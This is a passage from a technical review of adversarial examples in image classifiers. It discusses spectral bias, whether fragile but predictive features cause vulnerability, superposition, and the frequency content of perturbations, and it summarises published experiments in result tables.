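A second experiment tested whether networks could learn a signal hidden in a chosen frequency band. Ortega Caro and colleagues added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 training and test image, with a different pattern for each class. A network that learned these patterns could label every test image correctly. Without the patterns, the linear networks were 35% to 41% accurate. The table shows their accuracy with the patterns.

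| Network | Hidden layers | Low-frequency signal | Medium-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small kernels | 1 | 100% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Small kernels | 3 | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Image-sized kernels | 1 | 100% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Image-sized kernels | 3 | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 1 | 99.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Fully connected | 3 | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
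| Small filters, not shared | 1 | 100% | 44.4% | 46.2% |
| Small filters, not shared | 3 | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |

This is the most convincing evidence for the architectural bias. All the networks were given the same task, and all compute linear functions. A fully connected network could represent a rule based on the hidden signal, but it did not learn one during training. Only the networks with small kernels made much use of the medium- and high-frequency signals, and adding layers helped them greatly. The columns are not directly comparable, because the researchers made the high-frequency signal 1,000 times weaker than the low-frequency one.

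The last two rows come from locally connected networks, which use small filters but learn separate weights for each position in the image. These networks made much less use of the fine signals, so the full effect requires filters that are both small and the same at every position. Sharing weights matters because each shared kernel multiplies the spectrum of the whole image, so its frequency response affects β directly. When weights are not shared, small filters at different positions can combine into a coarse pattern.

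### How far the preference depends on the dataset

To see whether the preference depends on the data, Caro and colleagues trained networks on five datasets and measured the frequency below which half of the energy lies, both for β and for adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and SVHN, this frequency was higher for networks with small kernels than for those with image-sized kernels. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, did not follow this pattern. In the preprint, they found no difference between the MNIST networks, which they attribute to MNIST having no useful high-frequency information.

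The architecture therefore seems to make the network rely more on fine detail that already predicts the label. The journal version's abstract calls the effect independent of the training dataset, which is too strong a claim given the exceptions.

The link between weights and perturbations is also weaker than in theory. In a linear network, the most effective perturbation under an ℓ2 limit is proportional to the weights that separate the two classes. But across the networks in the preprint, the rank correlation between the spectra of β and of the perturbations was only 0.24 to 0.50, where 1 would mean the same order of frequencies. The researchers suggest that an attack can change a network's answer by exploiting only some of the network's features.

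Vision transformers provide a further test because most of their layers do not use convolution. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers to about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and compared them with a ResNet18 whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy. Perturbations against the transformers had more energy at low frequencies. Using smaller image patches shifted the perturbations toward higher frequencies, while learning separate weights for each patch position shifted them toward lower ones.

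Results from pretrained ImageNet networks are less consistent. Caro and colleagues found that perturbations against convolutional networks had higher frequencies than those against transformers. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a transformer was sensitive to medium and high frequencies, while the sensitivity of several convolutional networks fell at the highest ones. The first group measured perturbations from a multi-step attack and the second measured gradients on unaltered images, which may explain part of the difference. Pretrained networks also differ in training data and methods, so they provide weaker evidence about architecture than the controlled CIFAR-10 experiments.

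Kernel size affects which perturbations work best, not whether they work, since the preprint's attacks succeeded almost every time against every architecture.

### Normalisation and added noise

Rescaling the features can remove the delay in learning fine detail. If we divide each feature in the illustration by its standard deviation, both have class means of −1 and +1 and a variance of 1. Gradient descent then learns them at the same speed, and the classifier reaches 92% accuracy without first relying on the coarse feature for a long period. The result is no less fragile, however, because in the original units the classifier's boundary is still only 0.2 from the class means.

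Wang, Wu and colleagues suggested that batch normalisation may have a similar effect inside a real network. But ordinary input normalisation usually rescales each colour channel by a single number, which leaves the relative strengths of the spatial waves unchanged. It can still affect whether the principal-modes account applies. Combette and colleagues show that activation functions distort the similarities between inputs if the inputs are too large, even in a network with critical initial weights.

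Adding noise during training makes weak features less reliable. In the illustration, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features hardly affects the coarse feature but overwhelms the fine one. The best least-squares classifier for the noisy data gives the features equal weights. On clean data, it is 84.4% accurate, and the distance to its boundary is about 7.1.

Real networks respond in the same direction, though not always strongly. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to the training images shifted sensitivity slightly towards low frequencies. CIFAR-10 networks trained on severely noisy, blurred or JPEG-compressed images also became more sensitive to lower frequencies, as did ImageNet networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies in every dataset tested.

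### Penalties during training

Krishnamachari and colleagues also changed networks' sensitivity directly, by adding a penalty to the loss for any share of the squared gradient outside a chosen frequency band. They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images filtered to keep only frequencies up to a given radius, in cycles per image.

| Training method | Ordinary images | Radius 11 | Radius 7 | Radius 5 |
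|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| Penalty favouring low frequencies | 87.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 78.3% |
| Penalty favouring medium frequencies | 90.6% | 86.3% | 71.5% | 46.2% |
| Penalty favouring high frequencies | 93.5% | 76.4% | 34.5% | 25.1% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 94.5% | 84.4% | 32.4% | 19.5% |
| Adversarial training | 81.6% | 80.2% | 76.1% | 67.5% |

The low-frequency penalty lowered accuracy on ordinary images by nearly eight points, but the network kept most of its accuracy even at radius 5. The penalty favouring high frequencies changed the results much less. This makes sense because standard CIFAR-10 networks are already most sensitive to high frequencies, and because the penalty still lets a network use strong coarse waves, which need only small weights.

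How much accuracy a network loses by favouring low frequencies depends on the dataset. The loss was only 0.2 points on a 25-class subset of ImageNet. Encouraging sensitivity to all frequencies raised accuracy on that subset from 84.6% to 88.5%, so using a wider range can help. On SVHN, the penalties had no significant effect on accuracy.

Weight decay, the more common penalty on large weights, should also discourage a network from using fine detail, because weak features need large weights. In the illustration, adding half the sum of the squared weights to half the mean squared error gives the same classifier as adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.

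Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, measured the high-frequency energy of the first layer's kernels in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. Without weight decay, this energy grew to about 5.5 times its initial value. With weight decay it grew to 2.4 times, and with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to 2.6 times. Weight decay also raised test accuracy from 92.0% to 94.5% and improved accuracy on low-resolution images by more than six points.

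Lu's evidence does not establish the paper's conclusion that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter. Lu measures only the kernels' high-frequency energy, which would also fall if weight decay shrank the kernels equally at all frequencies. The network with weight decay also coped worse with Gaussian noise. A low-pass network should generally cope better, because most of the noise's power is outside the low frequencies.

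In Lu's other experiment, a network was trained to fit a sum of three sine waves, so the experiment measured function frequency. With moderate weight decay, the network captured the slowest wave 3% less well, the middle one 43% less well and the fastest 34% less well. This supports a link between weight decay and smoother functions but does not show that weight decay makes an image classifier ignore fine detail.

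### Where the linear picture may fail

A linear classifier misses most of the information needed to recognize images. In the preprint by Ortega Caro and colleagues, linear networks were at most 41% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 92% for ResNet18. An object can appear anywhere in a photograph, and moving it changes the phase of every wave. The average strength of each wave may therefore differ little between classes, even if its arrangement with other waves identifies the object. Deep networks can learn from these arrangements, but a linear classifier can't because it gives each wave a single weight.

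In the illustration, the fine feature is also the only additional source of accuracy. A deep network might instead correct its remaining errors by learning a more complicated function of the coarse content or memorising individual images. Whether it learns fine detail first depends on how strong that detail is and how complex the alternatives are, and the illustration captures only the strength of the detail.

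The principal-modes account is closer to a real network, but its proofs cover only fully connected networks with smooth, bounded activation functions and a fixed kernel, which excludes ReLU, convolution and training that changes the network's features. A network that learns its own features can amplify a weak but useful pattern, and would then learn it faster than the pattern's strength in the original images suggests.

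Even in simple image tasks, networks do not always learn the strongest patterns first. In the artificial datasets of Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, how well a pattern predicted the label seemed to matter more than how coarse it was. The linear account explains why coarse content has an advantage in photographs, but it cannot predict how much fine detail a particular deep network will use.

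## Are adversarial examples caused by features that predict well but break easily?

Many adversarial examples exploit features that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made the best-known case for this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, arguing that training for accuracy favours any predictive feature, however fragile. Earlier accounts mostly treated adversarial examples as aberrations, caused by the high dimension of image space or by chance patterns in the training data. If those accounts were complete, better training might remove adversarial examples without reducing accuracy. Later experiments support the 2019 explanation for many adversarial examples but show that others exploit quirks of a single network.

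### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In this theory, a feature is any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. The definitions cover two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and each feature f is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. E stands for the average over all images.

- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is greater than zero, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label.
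- A useful feature is robust if E[min y · f(x + δ)] is still greater than zero, where the minimum is over every perturbation δ within the size limit.
- A useful feature is non-robust if this worst-case average is below zero.

In the two-feature example from the previous section, both features have a usefulness of 0.71. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.2 can lower the coarse feature's usefulness only to 0.69, but it can lower the fine feature's usefulness to −0.71.

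Whether a feature is robust depends on the limit set on the size of changes to the image, and a larger limit makes more features non-robust. The definitions do not mention human vision, which matters only because researchers choose limits that leave an image looking the same to people. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial vulnerability as a human-centred phenomenon.

They also work out what adversarial training does when each class has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction. Ordinary training recovers Σ. For small enough ℓ2 limits, adversarial training recovers the correct class means but replaces Σ with

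½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ depends on the size limit. If λ = 1, a direction with a variance of 100 gets a new value of about 102, while one with a variance of 0.01 gets about 1.1. The classifier therefore treats the weak direction as roughly 110 times as variable as it really is and gives it much less weight.

### A training set of robust features

To test the theory on real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only robust features should predict the label. They took an adversarially trained network and treated the outputs of its second-to-last layer, g(x), as the features it uses. For each training image x, such as a dog, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until the changed image's features were close to g(x). They labeled the new image "dog", the same as x.

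Because the starting image is random, any property of it that the robust network ignores should not help predict the new label. This assumes that matching g(x) leaves all other features unchanged, which the researchers could not guarantee.

A network trained on these images without adversarial training resisted attacks on the original test images fairly well. As a control, the researchers built a second set the same way using the features of a standard network, and training on it gave good accuracy but almost no robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with these results for ℓ∞ attacks.

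| Network | Ordinary images | Attack of 3/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Trained on the robust set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Trained on the control set | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Against attacks of strength 3/255, changing only the training images raised accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2%, so vulnerability depends partly on the data. At 8/255, the benefit almost disappears. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also found limited robustness under stronger attacks, and concluded that removing fragile features from the data is not enough because the models are another source of vulnerability.

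Crawford and colleagues think the training set is the cause. They repeated the construction using the features of the network trained on the robust set. The new images looked much more like those made from a standard network than those from an adversarially trained one, which suggests that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. Most successful attacks on it at 8/255 also changed features that similar networks shared. A set of images does not fully determine which features a network will learn, so a robust network's features can be hard to transfer to another network this way.

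### Training on labels that look wrong

In the second construction, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and added a small perturbation that made a standard network assign the image to that class. They then changed the image's label to the target class. For example, a picture of a dog might be barely altered but labeled "cat".

They made two versions of this training set, a random version with random target classes and a fixed version where the target class depends on the original class. In the fixed version, all dogs get one wrong label and all cats get another. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

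| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

For CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2/255. A person who learned from the random set would find almost no connection between pictures and labels and would score about 10% on the test. A person who learned from the fixed set would learn to call every dog a cat and would score close to zero. The network trained on the fixed set scored 43.7%, although only the perturbations contained clues to the correct use of each label.

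In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explain why this counts against the view that adversarial examples are only aberrations. The new network's success on ordinary test images means that at least some of the perturbations contain patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary images. If the perturbations exploited only meaningless quirks of the first network, a new network could learn to link those quirks to the labels, but it would fail on the test because ordinary images don't contain them in any useful way.

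This also helps explain why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a perturbation made for one network also fools others. Independently trained networks come to use some of the same fragile features because they learn from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from this set, although five architectures are too few to measure the relationship precisely.

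The same result implies a way to sabotage training. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran points out that an attacker could perturb every training image towards the next class in the list while leaving all the labels correct. By symmetry, the network should then label ordinary test images as the previous class 43.7% of the time.

### Other explanations for the relabelling result

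The random-target result is weaker evidence than its higher accuracy suggests, because the perturbations can also slightly strengthen robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. With random targets, the feature is uncorrelated with the new labels before the attack. Afterward, it is on average 0.1 higher for images labeled "cat" and 0.1 lower for images labeled "dog", and a network might learn from that difference. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such leakage could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy.

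Leakage cannot explain the fixed-target result. In that set, cats are labeled "dog" and dogs are labeled "cat", so the robust feature still points strongly away from the assigned label after the attack. A network that learned to rely on that feature would misclassify ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the fixed-target set partly for this reason.

The fixed-target result varies between replications. Crawford and colleagues obtained 33.4%, and Nakkiran obtained 33.2% with ℓ2 perturbations and 23.7% with ℓ∞ ones, all well above chance. But Nakkiran's ℓ∞ network gave 40.4% of ordinary test images the label that the training set had paired with their visible content, so it followed the visible content more often than the hidden patterns. The ℓ2 network followed the hidden patterns slightly more often.

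Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that the experiment is a special case of learning from another model's mistakes. He trained a network on unmodified images whose labels were all wrong, and the network still worked on the original test set. These mistakes can be informative because they are not random. A mediocre classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse in a field as a frog, and a new network can learn the same association. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is their own hypothesis in another form, because the new network can benefit only if the first network's features work on ordinary images.

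In Wallace's experiment, this information is in the choice of wrong label. In the fixed-target set, the original class determines the wrong label, so the information must be in the perturbations. This makes the fixed-target result better evidence about adversarial examples.

The formal definition also has a problem. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh shows that one can build a useful, non-robust feature by adding a robust, predictive feature to a fragile, meaningless one. An attacker can reverse the sum by changing only the meaningless part, so the sum meets the definition even though its fragile part does not predict the label. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense.

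This objection affects the definition more than the experiment. If real perturbations changed only the meaningless part, the fixed-target set would link the predictive part to the wrong labels, and a network trained on it would fail on ordinary images. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses, but researchers still have not agreed on a definition of a non-robust feature that matches that claim.

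### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran also showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features that a new network can learn. A standard attack changes the image to lower the target network's loss for the wrong class. His attack also lowers the average loss of ten other networks for the correct class, so that the perturbation fools the target network but not the others. All the networks were ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10, and he tested whether the adversarial examples transferred to newly trained ones.

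| Attack (ℓ∞, 8/255) | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the relabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The last column shows the results of repeating the fixed-target experiment. With his perturbations, the new network learned only the visible content and gave 75.9% of test images the shifted label. The perturbations fooled the network they were made for almost every time, but they helped a new network very little, if at all.

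In another experiment, he produced a fragile network from data with no fragile features. The images were all black or all white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels were wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels, which require the output to change sharply between very similar images. This resembles the earlier experiments on spectral bias, in which networks learned a slowly varying rule first and label noise later.

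Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and a footnote in their paper cites Nakkiran's examples as a case with a different cause. They mainly argue that removing a network's quirks would still leave it vulnerable, because attackers could exploit the fragile features.

### How common the two kinds are

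Whether an attack exploits fragile features or a network's blind spots depends on the attack's strength. To distinguish the two cases, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the target network from different random starting weights. For each successful adversarial example, they measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output, then divided this by the typical difference in output between ordinary images from the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies respond roughly as if the image had changed class. A score near 0 means that the perturbation works only on the target network, and the researchers call these cases adversarial bugs.

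The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10. The third column is for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly.

| Attack limit (ℓ∞) | Standard | SAM | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
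| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Very weak attacks on the standard network mostly exploited blind spots, but almost no attacks did so at 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The explanation by Ilyas and colleagues therefore seems to cover most attacks that researchers normally use against standard networks. The high percentages for the adversarially trained network are shares of fewer successful attacks, since it still classified 78.8% of images correctly at 5/255.

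SAM reduced the share of blind spots but did not make the network's features more robust. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the shared features was 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 for the adversarially trained network. Blind spots and fragile features can therefore need different remedies.

Blind spots are also easier to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. Standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for those made with Nakkiran's method, where the network usually went back to the correct answer.

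The measurement assumes that networks with the same design learn the same useful features from different starting weights. If only one network learned a feature, the method would count an attack on that feature as a blind spot, even if the feature predicted the label well. The researchers also expect a continuous range between the two kinds, so they use the 0.10 cutoff for convenience.

### Do the features help with other kinds of learning?

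Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features are truly useful. They argue that a useful feature should help under many training methods, not only when a network learns from labels. They built robust and non-robust training sets from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet by matching a network's features. They then trained networks with labels and in three ways that don't use labels: contrastive learning (which gives altered copies of an image similar representations), filling in missing patches, and removing added noise. To compare the results, they trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached after the same kind of training on ordinary images.

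On Tiny ImageNet, the non-robust set scored 0.645 with ordinary training but only 0.141 with noise removal, while the robust set scored 0.880 and 0.861 respectively. On CIFAR-10 with contrastive learning, the non-robust set scored 0.433 and the robust set 0.791. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

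This limits how widely the features are useful, but the score of 0.645 still supports the claim that they predict labels. The comparison also favours robust features, because the researchers extracted both kinds from networks that had learned from labels, and picking out a faint pattern helps little in training without labels. Filling in a missing patch, for example, mainly requires getting its strong, visible content right. Networks trained without labels may have fragile features of their own that this experiment could not detect.

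### Interference between features

Another proposal is that adversarial examples result from how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the space of the units' outputs, which researchers call superposition. With more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, where only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can choose which features to activate. If a hundred features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.1 raises the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

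Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in a small model that compresses 100 features into 20 units and reconstructs them. Such a model learns to store more features when most of them are zero on a typical input. They trained 30 models, varying how often the features were active, and found that models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, with one clear exception when features shared directions in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average interference between features was about twice as high in an ordinary model as in a robust one.

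Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study it in ImageNet ResNet18s. These rewrite a layer's outputs as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the outputs of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of a network, a strong attack increased the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a weaker, one-step attack hardly changed it.

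The evidence is strong for the small models, where the researchers controlled superposition, but much weaker for real networks, where they could not. The ResNet18 result also fits the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training stops a network from using fragile features, the network has fewer features to store, so superposition would fall even if it did not cause the vulnerability.

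The two explanations are compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features. On that view, a new network can learn from adversarial examples because they contain useful patterns, and small changes to those patterns have large effects because the features interfere.

### Are non-robust features high-frequency?

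Non-robust features probably tend to have high spatial frequencies, though the definition doesn't require it. When two features are equally useful, the one that varies less is easier to reverse, as in the two-feature example. In photographs, the waves that vary least are mostly the high-frequency ones.

Combinations of coarse waves can also be fragile. Photographs with more red on average also tend to have more green and blue, so the difference between average blue and average red varies less across photographs than either value does alone. A small but consistent difference in colour balance could therefore predict the class but be easy to reverse, even though it has a spatial frequency of zero. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 can raise every blue value by about 4/255. Nakkiran gives a similar example: an attack that makes a classifier label a dog as a plane makes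 the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky.

The relabelling experiments show that perturbations contain useful patterns, but they do not measure the patterns' frequencies, so they do not settle the matter. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on almost invisible high-pass images, which Engstrom and colleagues see as another case of networks learning from patterns that mean nothing to people. But those networks show only that fine detail is predictive, and some fine detail, such as a sharp, high-contrast outline, may be quite robust.

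The reason people overlook non-robust features is also uncertain. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, mentions that human vision may not be sharp enough, or that people may be unable to grasp high-frequency patterns spread across a whole image. It also raises the question of whether such features are real aspects of the world or artefacts. The relabelling result is compatible with either answer, since it shows that the features predict labels in new images from the same source.

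### Fragile features in unmodified photographs

A feature that is useful on average can still mislead a network on some images, even without an attacker. In the two-feature example, each feature alone gives the wrong answer 16% of the time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They sorted the images by which network classified them correctly.

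| Correct network | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Standard only | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Robust only | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.6% |

Zhang and colleagues then applied low-pass filters to the images and retested the standard network. On the images that only the standard network had classified correctly, its accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% with a filter radius of 30 cycles per image. On those that only the robust network had classified correctly, it rose from 0% to 31.8% with a radius of 50. They call the misleading patterns in the second group natural jammers, and conclude that fine detail can lead the network to a wrong answer.

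Accuracy started at 100% in the first group and 0% in the second because of how the researchers selected the images. It could only fall in the first group and rise in the second, so almost any change to the images would move both figures in the direction observed. For example, if every image were so borderline that any small edit left the standard network with a 50% chance of being correct, accuracy would move to 50% in both groups even if high frequencies had no special role. The two published figures also come from different filters, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

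The images that both networks classified correctly provide a partial check, because the standard network's accuracy on them also started at 100%. With a radius of 50, it fell to 85.1%, which amounts to about 4,900 new errors, compared with about 680 corrections in the robust-only group. Removing fine detail therefore helps the standard network on some images but makes it less accurate overall.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the fine detail is harmful in itself by moving it from one image to another. They took the waves above 50 cycles from an image that only the robust network had classified correctly and combined them with the coarser waves of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the combined image the wrong label it had given the first image in only 0.17% of random pairs. When they recombined an image's own coarse and fine waves, it kept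 its wrong label 99.9% of the time, so splitting and rejoining the waves did not cause the difference.

This counts against the idea of a fixed harmful pattern, because fine detail that could produce the wrong label by itself should also do so in many other images. The researchers conclude that the detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the coarse structure of its own image, a dependence they call spectral-spatial locking.

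The result is still compatible with a weaker fixed effect. Suppose the fine detail always adds two points to the score for "wolf". That would cause an error in a dog photograph that otherwise scores five for "dog" and four for "wolf", but not in a bus photograph that scores nine for "bus" and zero for "wolf". Both networks had classified the receiving images correctly, so the correct class probably had a large lead in many of them. Transplanting the fine detail into borderline images would be a stricter test of whether alignment matters.

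The robust-only group is also unstable. After Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% from the edges of the images and resized them, 738 of the 2,140 images left the group and 873 others joined it. They describe this as vulnerability moving from one image to another, but we would also expect this if many of the images were borderline. The group also changed when they repeated the comparison with different architectures. The overlap between the resulting groups (the images in both as a share of those in either) was typically below 0.15. Random groups of this size would have an overlap of about 0.02, so some images tend to mislead several standard networks, but most of the errors are specific to particular networks.

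## Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency, and does removing high frequencies make a network robust?

Adversarial perturbations can have any spatial frequency, and removing high frequencies does not by itself make a network robust. Attacks on standard CIFAR-10 networks rely heavily on high-frequency detail, so many researchers suspected that it was the whole problem. On other datasets and architectures, attacks depend more on low or intermediate frequencies. Networks that resist attacks usually have a different frequency profile from standard ones, but a network given that profile directly is much less robust than they are.

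### The spectrum of a perturbation

Yin and colleagues attacked every CIFAR-10 test image with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels using the gradient while limiting the total change. For each successful attack, they subtracted the original image from the altered one and took the Fourier transform of the difference. They then averaged the strength of each frequency component across all successful attacks.

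Perturbations against a standard network had about the same strength at every frequency, while those against an adversarially trained network were strongest at low frequencies, much as photographs are.

Like Gaussian noise, a perturbation with a flat spectrum is high-frequency only in comparison with photographs. Whether it looks high-frequency also depends on how researchers add up the power. Most of the waves in a 32-pixel image are in the octave from 8 to 16 cycles, so a flat spectrum has about 59% of its power there. The same perturbation therefore looks flat in a chart of average power per wave and strongly high-frequency in a chart of total power per octave.

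Yin and colleagues caution that these spectra depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation. A spectrum shows the frequencies at which one attack could most easily cause errors, but perturbations at other frequencies may work as well.

### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map shows how sensitive a network is to each frequency. Yin and colleagues added a single wave to each test image, with a fixed strength and a random sign in each colour channel, and recorded the network's error rate. They repeated this for every wave and plotted the error rates as colours, with the lowest frequencies at the centre of the map.

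The standard CIFAR-10 network made many errors under perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with Gaussian noise both made networks far more robust at high frequencies, but slightly less robust at the very lowest. In a second test with random noise of fixed strength, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the other two when the noise contained only the few lowest frequencies. It did much worse than the other two when the noise contained only high frequencies.

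On CIFAR-10, each wave in these maps had an ℓ2 norm of 4 per colour channel, which changes a typical pixel value by about 0.125, four times the usual adversarial limit of 8/255. The waves are also not chosen to fool the network on a particular image. A heat map therefore measures average sensitivity to strong, simple patterns, and a network that does well on it could still fail when an attacker picks the pattern.

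A poor result is more informative. If a network often fails when someone adds an arbitrary wave of some frequency, an attacker who can choose the wave's phase and combine it with waves of nearby frequencies should find errors there more easily. Yin and colleagues use this argument to explain why JPEG compression fails as a defence. The standard network is vulnerable at nearly every frequency, so an attacker can use the waves that remain after compression. Researchers had proposed JPEG compression several times, assuming that it removes the fine detail that contains the perturbations.

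The low-pass filter with B = 15 described earlier keeps 225 of the 1,024 coefficients in a CIFAR-10 image. If an attacker does not know about the filter and spreads the perturbation evenly across all the coefficients, the filter removes 78% of the perturbation's power and leaves 47% of its ℓ2 norm. An attacker who knows about the filter can put the whole ℓ2 allowance into the 225 coefficients it keeps and lose nothing. A fair test of a filtering defence therefore needs an adaptive attack, meaning one that takes the defence into account.

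### How the dataset changes the answer

Much of the early evidence came from CIFAR-10. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from it. They used the discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into waves like the Fourier transform, and numbered the frequencies from 0 (coarsest) to 63 (finest).

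They first measured how strongly each frequency in a perturbation affected the output of a ResNet-18. In the standard CIFAR-10 network, high frequencies had the most effect, and adversarial training shifted the effect towards lower ones. In the standard TinyImageNet and ImageNet networks, low and middle frequencies already had the most effect. The pattern was similar with a different architecture, with ℓ2 attacks and with shrunken images, so image size alone does not explain the difference.

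They then restricted attacks to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the standard network and low-frequency attacks against the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum but did not change whether high- or low-frequency attacks worked better.

Attacks restricted to a frequency band still put some power outside it if they use an ℓ∞ limit. Such an attack changes each pixel by the same amount up or down, which turns a smooth wave into a square one. A square wave has about 19% of its power at frequencies above the original wave's. Attacks with an ℓ2 limit do not have this problem.

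In a third experiment, Maiya and colleagues examined which frequencies networks need for ordinary accuracy. They randomly removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images, then tested the networks on normal images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network could evidently learn most of what it needed from higher frequencies, which fits its greater sensitivity to them.

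Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, made Fourier heat maps for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with the same image size, using the same wave strength for both. The CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to low and high frequencies, while the SVHN network was sensitive only to low ones. SVHN images also have more of their power at low frequencies than CIFAR-10 images do.

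Other researchers designed attacks to use low frequencies from the start. Maiya and colleagues credit Guo and colleagues (2019) with the first of these. Sharma and colleagues (2019) then found that such attacks had a high success rate against adversarially trained ImageNet networks. According to Bernhard and colleagues, the attacks also needed fewer steps than ordinary ones. Adversarially trained networks are most sensitive to low frequencies, so searching only those frequencies is more efficient.

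### How the architecture changes the answer

Convolutional networks and vision transformers tend to be vulnerable at different frequencies. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked both kinds of network with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They then low-pass filtered the adversarial images, gradually raising the cutoff.

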